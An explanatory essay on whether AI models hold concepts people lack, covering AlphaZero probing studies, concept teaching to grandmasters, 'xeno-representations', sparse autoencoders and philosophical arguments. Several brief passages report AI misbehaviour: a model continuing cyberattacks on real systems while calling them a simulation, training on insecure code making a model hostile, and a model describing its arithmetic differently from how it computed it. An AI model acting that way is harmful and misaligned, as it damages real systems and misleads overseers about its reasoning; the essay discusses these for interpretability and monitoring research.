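The probes found many of the concepts in the network. They did poorly until about 32,000 training steps, then improved quickly. The researchers also worked out how much each kind of piece contributed to the network's rating of a position. After 128,000 steps, the values were close to those beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns. The network evidently didn't need human examples to learn human concepts, since playing chess well requires treating the loss of a queen as bad.

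The match was incomplete. Late in training, the probes became worse at predicting a conventional chess engine's material score from AlphaZero's later layers. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into recurring components without using human labels, they could not explain most of the components in those layers. AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from those of human players. The earliest recorded human games overwhelmingly begin with the same first move, and first moves became more varied over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero started with all the moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. The results also varied between training runs. In one well-known opening, AlphaZero strongly preferred one reply in two runs and, in two others, preferred a different reply that experts consider just as good.

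Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, draw a bolder conclusion about another program, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They describe its late layers as thinking like aliens. Their probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to about 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but usually only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18.

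A simpler explanation is that the late layers have to choose a move, and once the network has accounted for control of the centre, it may not need to keep a separate record of it. The last layers of a language model similarly focus on choosing a word. The fading of a familiar concept doesn't show that an unfamiliar one has replaced it. The tests were also small, with only 40 positions per concept in one data set. The most flexible of the three kinds of probe did worst throughout, although it received the most information, which suggests it had too few examples to learn from.

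### Teaching unfamiliar concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unfamiliar concepts directly. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and many worse ones. For each position, the researchers looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that separates the preferred line from the worse ones:

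v · z⁺_t > v · z⁻_t for every move t

Here z⁺_t is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻_t is the activation after t moves of a worse one. The direction might represent an advantage of the preferred plan, such as more active pieces. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

This gave many candidates, including known concepts and directions that worked for only one position. The researchers first tested whether each candidate was teachable. They trained an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept a direction only if they could rebuild it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than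 from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both steps.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

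| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. The experiment had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have improved partly because they learned to expect counterintuitive moves.

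In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which justifies a detour that looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas White would be lost if the pawn had not advanced.

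A chess player can explain every part of this plan in words, but it is harder to say what the plan has in common with the concept's other puzzles. Schut and colleagues describe the concept generally as exploiting weaknesses to improve one's pieces, and they doubt that this captures the whole idea. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterward. That is an improvement of only two puzzles, but it suggests that people can learn a concept from examples before anyone can define it.

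*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, concludes that this knowledge is not beyond human grasp. That is reasonable for the concepts tested. However, the grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker program had already learned from a small set of examples, so the experiment could not have found a concept that people are unable to learn.

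### From chess to language models

AlphaZero learned some human concepts by learning to win at chess, without any human examples. Language models do learn from human examples, so one would expect them to share more concepts with people. But chess has few rules, and people and AlphaZero both play to win. A model may arrive at human concepts more easily there than in areas where people disagree about the goal.

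AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts appeared where it had become better than people at a task with a clear score. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming can reward the result alone, so it resembles self-play more than pretraining does. The chess experiments are therefore a better guide to this later stage of training than to pretraining. Schut and colleagues' test of novelty would still be hard to apply to a language model, because the test depends on having AlphaZero's games and human games as separate sources, and a language model's own text always derives partly from human text.

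Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that they need new shared words. In their demonstrations, one new word controls the length of a model's answers and another makes its answers more varied. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers then asked a model what such a word meant. They trained a vector for a new word that made Google's Gemma answer in a single sentence, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack". They call a word like this, which affects the model but makes little sense to people, a machine-only synonym.

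Only the label is strange here, since anyone can understand the concept of a one-sentence answer. The researchers also knew what they had trained the new word to do. If they had instead found the vector inside the model, with only the word "lack" to explain it, they might have mistaken it for something much more mysterious.

### Xeno-representations

Pierucci and colleagues make the most explicit case that language models may have concepts people lack. They define three sets:

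- M contains every distinction that a particular model represents and uses.
- H contains the members of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them.
- X contains the rest of M.

Pierucci and colleagues call the members of X xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign". Schut and colleagues use similar letters, but their H stands for what people already know, so a concept enters H when a grandmaster learns it. Pierucci and colleagues' definition depends on whether "available" concepts are those people already have or those they could acquire. In 1700, nobody had the concept of natural selection, though people could have understood it. The paper first raises the possibility of concepts that people cannot represent, but its definition requires only that people have no adequate concept, and its conclusion expresses hope for eventual understanding. It is easy to believe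 that models have some concepts people don't yet have, since science keeps adding new ones. The claim that people could never acquire some of a model's concepts needs much more evidence.

A language's lack of a word for something is not enough to support either claim. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, where English has one. English speakers can still see the difference and describe it with an adjective.

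Their own examples of what a model might represent are more exotic. They ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a model represents love as the vector z_A and the theorem as z_B, the points between them are

z(α) = (1 − α) z_A + α z_B, for α between 0 and 1

and the halfway point is simply the average. But any two vectors have an average, just as any two places on a map have a midpoint, which may be in the sea. Pierucci and colleagues agree that the point matters only if the model makes some stable use of it. They don't report a model that does.

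### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that such representations could exist. They treat a property as any set of a model's possible internal states. The states in which the model is about to refuse form one such set, and so does a random selection of states. A description is a finite string of symbols, so people can list all possible descriptions in order. Cantor's theorem implies that no such list can cover all the subsets of an infinite set. If a model had infinitely many states, some of its properties would therefore have no description.

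Real models store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, N, and 2^N properties, one for each set of states. A person could in principle describe any property by listing its states, but most of the lists would be impossibly long.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to almost anything. A memory of 20 bits, too small to store the word "cat" at the usual 8 bits per letter, has 1,048,576 states and therefore 2^1,048,576 properties. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows only about 2^6,644 texts of 1,000 characters, so nearly all the properties have no description of that length. Nobody would conclude that the memory contains ideas beyond human understanding. A human brain has vastly more states, so by the same argument it would have far more properties that its owner could not describe.

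Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that the system never uses, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. They require a representation to track some regularity and take part in the model's computation. Once researchers have found such a representation, they can give an exact, finite description of it using its coordinates, as in "the states whose reading along this direction exceeds 3". A xeno-representation that researchers can locate is therefore not one of the indescribable properties in the counting argument. The difficulty would be understanding what the coordinates stand for, which the counting argument doesn't address.

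Pierucci and colleagues also cite theorems showing that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. A network could therefore compute with distinctions people don't make, but the theorems don't show that training on human text produces any. The paper leaves this question to experiment.

### Where researchers look

Pierucci and colleagues compare the fact that researchers keep finding familiar representations, when so many are possible, to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of extraterrestrial life in such a large universe. They argue that researchers find familiar concepts because they use methods that look for them. A probe needs examples that a person has labelled. Other methods compare activations on two kinds of text that a person has chosen, or begin with a description of a personality trait.

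This is a fair criticism of a lot of research. McGrath and colleagues could find king safety in AlphaZero because they had a formula for it. Ponde and colleagues also chose their categories in advance, both when they studied the language models discussed earlier and when they studied networks that classify photographs. In the photograph experiments, sleeping and standing cats produced almost the same pattern of activations. Such a test can show that a network barely distinguishes two things that people consider different, but it can't reveal a distinction that only the network makes. The Jacobian lens is similarly limited, because it has directions only for tokens in the model's vocabulary.

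The criticism fits sparse autoencoders less well, because people describe the features and choose which ones to publish only after training. Their choices can still mislead readers, since a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge makes a better example than one nobody can explain. Publishing a random sample of features, including any that nobody can explain, would correct much of this bias.

If the methods are biased towards familiar concepts, finding few unfamiliar ones is weak evidence that there are none. It also isn't evidence that there are many. The best place to look for more is whatever the less biased methods leave unexplained.

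### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders leave a lot of a model's activations unexplained. Those that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance, so they missed up to about a third. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so what the reconstruction missed was evidently useful to the model.

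The autoencoders' error is partly systematic. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear formula could predict about half of it from the original activation.

Some of the remainder, the part of the model's activity that the autoencoder's features don't capture, consists of ordinary human concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in their largest autoencoder. The other boroughs were presumably somewhere in the remainder. The autoencoder had too few features to cover everything the model had learned, and it missed rare subjects first.

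Interpretability methods can also miss familiar concepts because of the shape of their representation in the model. A standard sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction, so it has no single feature for weekdays arranged in a circle. A related problem affects steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations to strengthen some behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, covering behaviours that all had ordinary descriptions. Steering was unreliable when a single direction was a poor approximation of how the model represented the behaviour.

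Features that people can't explain are better candidates for unfamiliar concepts than the missing variance, because researchers can at least locate them. But they may be artifacts of the autoencoder. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and others in which the results depended heavily on the autoencoder's training settings. An unexplained feature would be stronger evidence of an unfamiliar concept if it reappeared with different settings and methods.

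Larger and better autoencoders should help settle whether models hold concepts that people lack. If they resolve more of the remainder into concepts people recognize, such as boroughs, the case for alien concepts weakens. It would be stronger if they kept finding the same features and people still couldn't tell what those features tracked.

### A test for unfamiliar concepts

Pierucci and colleagues propose a test along these lines. Researchers should look for a structure that they can find again across many prompts, that affects what the model does, and that resists description even though the structure itself is stable. For the effect on behaviour, they change the internal variable Z and check whether the probabilities of some outcome Y change:

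P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

The word "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They also have to try random changes of the same size, since any large change might disrupt the model. And they should look for candidates in one set of data and test them in another, to rule out coincidences.

A structure that passed these checks would be real and the model would use it, but it would be much harder to tell why people couldn't describe it. Suppose a direction responds to both Tuesdays and tax law because the tool failed to separate two features. The direction could be stable and affect the model's output, and every attempt to describe it in a single phrase could fail, even though it contained only two familiar ideas. Researchers would have to try splitting a candidate into parts before calling it a new concept.

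Most of the paper's imagined examples don't settle what should count as a concept people lack either. One makes distant words more likely to share a letter, which is odd for a model to represent but easy to state. Another tracks a joint relation between clause depth, position, punctuation and length. Grammar books have no term for this relation, but that description conveys much of it.

The grandmasters' example suggests another check. Researchers could show people examples on which a structure is active, then test whether they can predict when it will be active on new ones. If they can, people can learn the concept even though no word for it exists. If they can't, but another model learns it from the same examples, that would be evidence that people have trouble acquiring the concept. They might still be able to understand it in principle, since a rule with 400 simple conditions would be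 too long for anyone to remember even if each condition were familiar.

For safety, finding a structure may matter more than naming it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that developers test for dangers they already have words for, such as deception and power-seeking. If some unnamed pattern reliably came before harmful actions, a monitor could watch for it without a name. They acknowledge that their most concrete example involves a familiar concept, the difference between a simulation and reality. During cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it had access to real systems. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks. Investigators couldn't tell from the text how much the difference between simulation and reality had influenced what the model did.

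### Davidson on untranslatable concepts

Some philosophers doubt that the idea of a completely untranslatable set of concepts makes sense. The classic argument comes from Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), which is about people and their languages. Davidson argues that to find out what a speaker means, an interpreter has to match the speaker's sentences with the circumstances in which they are spoken. This works only if the interpreter assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. If every attempt at interpretation fails, the interpreter has no reason to think that the noises are a language at all. An interpreter who mostly succeeds shares most of the speaker's concepts.

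Smaller differences remain possible, but it is often unclear whether they are differences of belief or of meaning. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and a companion calls it a "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. The companion may have misjudged the position of the mast or may use the word differently. An interpreter has to decide which by considering what else the companion says.

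Davidson's argument makes it hard to believe that a model could write sensible English while all its concepts are alien. It is weaker against the claim that a model has a few alien concepts among many shared ones. It also concerns what speakers mean, and an activation isn't something anyone says. Pierucci and colleagues would reply that researchers can establish what a pattern does without translating it. A follower of Davidson could answer that having a function doesn't make a pattern a concept, since a valve in an engine has a function too.

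The chess experiment fits between these positions. Schut and colleagues had good evidence that their directions corresponded to certain kinds of strong plan before anyone could say exactly what those plans had in common. But they could recognize a strong plan only because people and AlphaZero play the same game by the same rules. As Davidson would expect, they relied on a great deal of common ground to find what was unfamiliar.

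Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson ties what can exist too closely to what people can conceive. Nagel imagines people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, and any of them who made Davidson's argument would reach a false conclusion about what others could think. Ordinary adults may be limited in the same way compared with some other mind. The example shows that there could be concepts beyond human reach, but it does not establish whether any language model has them.

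### Meaning outside the network

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start instead from externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. People used the word "water" to refer to a particular chemical substance long before anyone knew its composition. Their contact with the substance made this possible, not a description of it in their minds.

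Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, that rates loan applicants. On an externalist view, a rating can be about credit risk because of the system's history and how people use it, even if nothing inside the network resembles a banker's idea of risk. Cappelen and Dever want to adapt such theories to machines by removing the parts that apply only to humans.

If they are right, a model's strange internal format is no reason to expect that it holds concepts people lack. To find out what a feature represents, researchers should ask what it came to track during training and what the model uses it for. For a model trained on human text, the answer will often be something that people write about.

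This doesn't guarantee that the answer is something people can understand. AlphaZero's concepts tracked real patterns on the board that even world champions had not mastered. Under externalism, having a concept also doesn't require knowing what it refers to, so a feature could have a definite meaning that nobody has discovered. The theory is easier to apply to SmartCredit's output, which banks would use and argue about, than to a feature deep inside a network. If a feature responds to both Tuesdays and tax law, its training history may not settle whether it represents one, the other, or some category that covers both.

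### Alien minds and human characters

In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki uses "alien" in another sense. As Pierucci and colleagues explain, he means that advanced AI comes from a process fundamentally unlike biological evolution and development, and that its abilities don't fall on a single scale with human ones. A system might do original research in mathematics and still fail at something a child can do. These differences are a good reason not to assume that a model will be reliable wherever a person with similar achievements would be, but they are weak evidence about whether people can understand its concepts. AlphaZero also came from a process very unlike biological evolution and development, and it still came to value chess pieces much as people do.

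The persona selection model emphasizes what language models have in common with people. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many kinds of characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, people can describe the Assistant's beliefs, goals and habits in roughly the terms they use for each other. This would help explain why training a model on insecure code can make it hostile in unrelated conversations. People would expect a character who deliberately writes dangerous code to be unpleasant in other ways too.

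Marks and colleagues contrast this with the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On that view, the underlying model is an agent that only plays the part of the Assistant and has its own goals, which might be "alien or inscrutable". They place the two views at opposite ends of a range, and use the shoggoth view to ask how much the Assistant's character leaves unexplained.

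A model can present an understandable character even if the mechanism that produces it is hard to understand. Claude explained how it added 36 and 59 as one would expect from a person who had learned arithmetic at school, but the network used another method. The persona selection model could be entirely right about the Assistant's goals even if some of the computation that produces the Assistant involves distinctions nobody has thought of. Stronger evidence against it would be a model that, across many situations, kept pursuing a goal that made no sense for any character in human writing.
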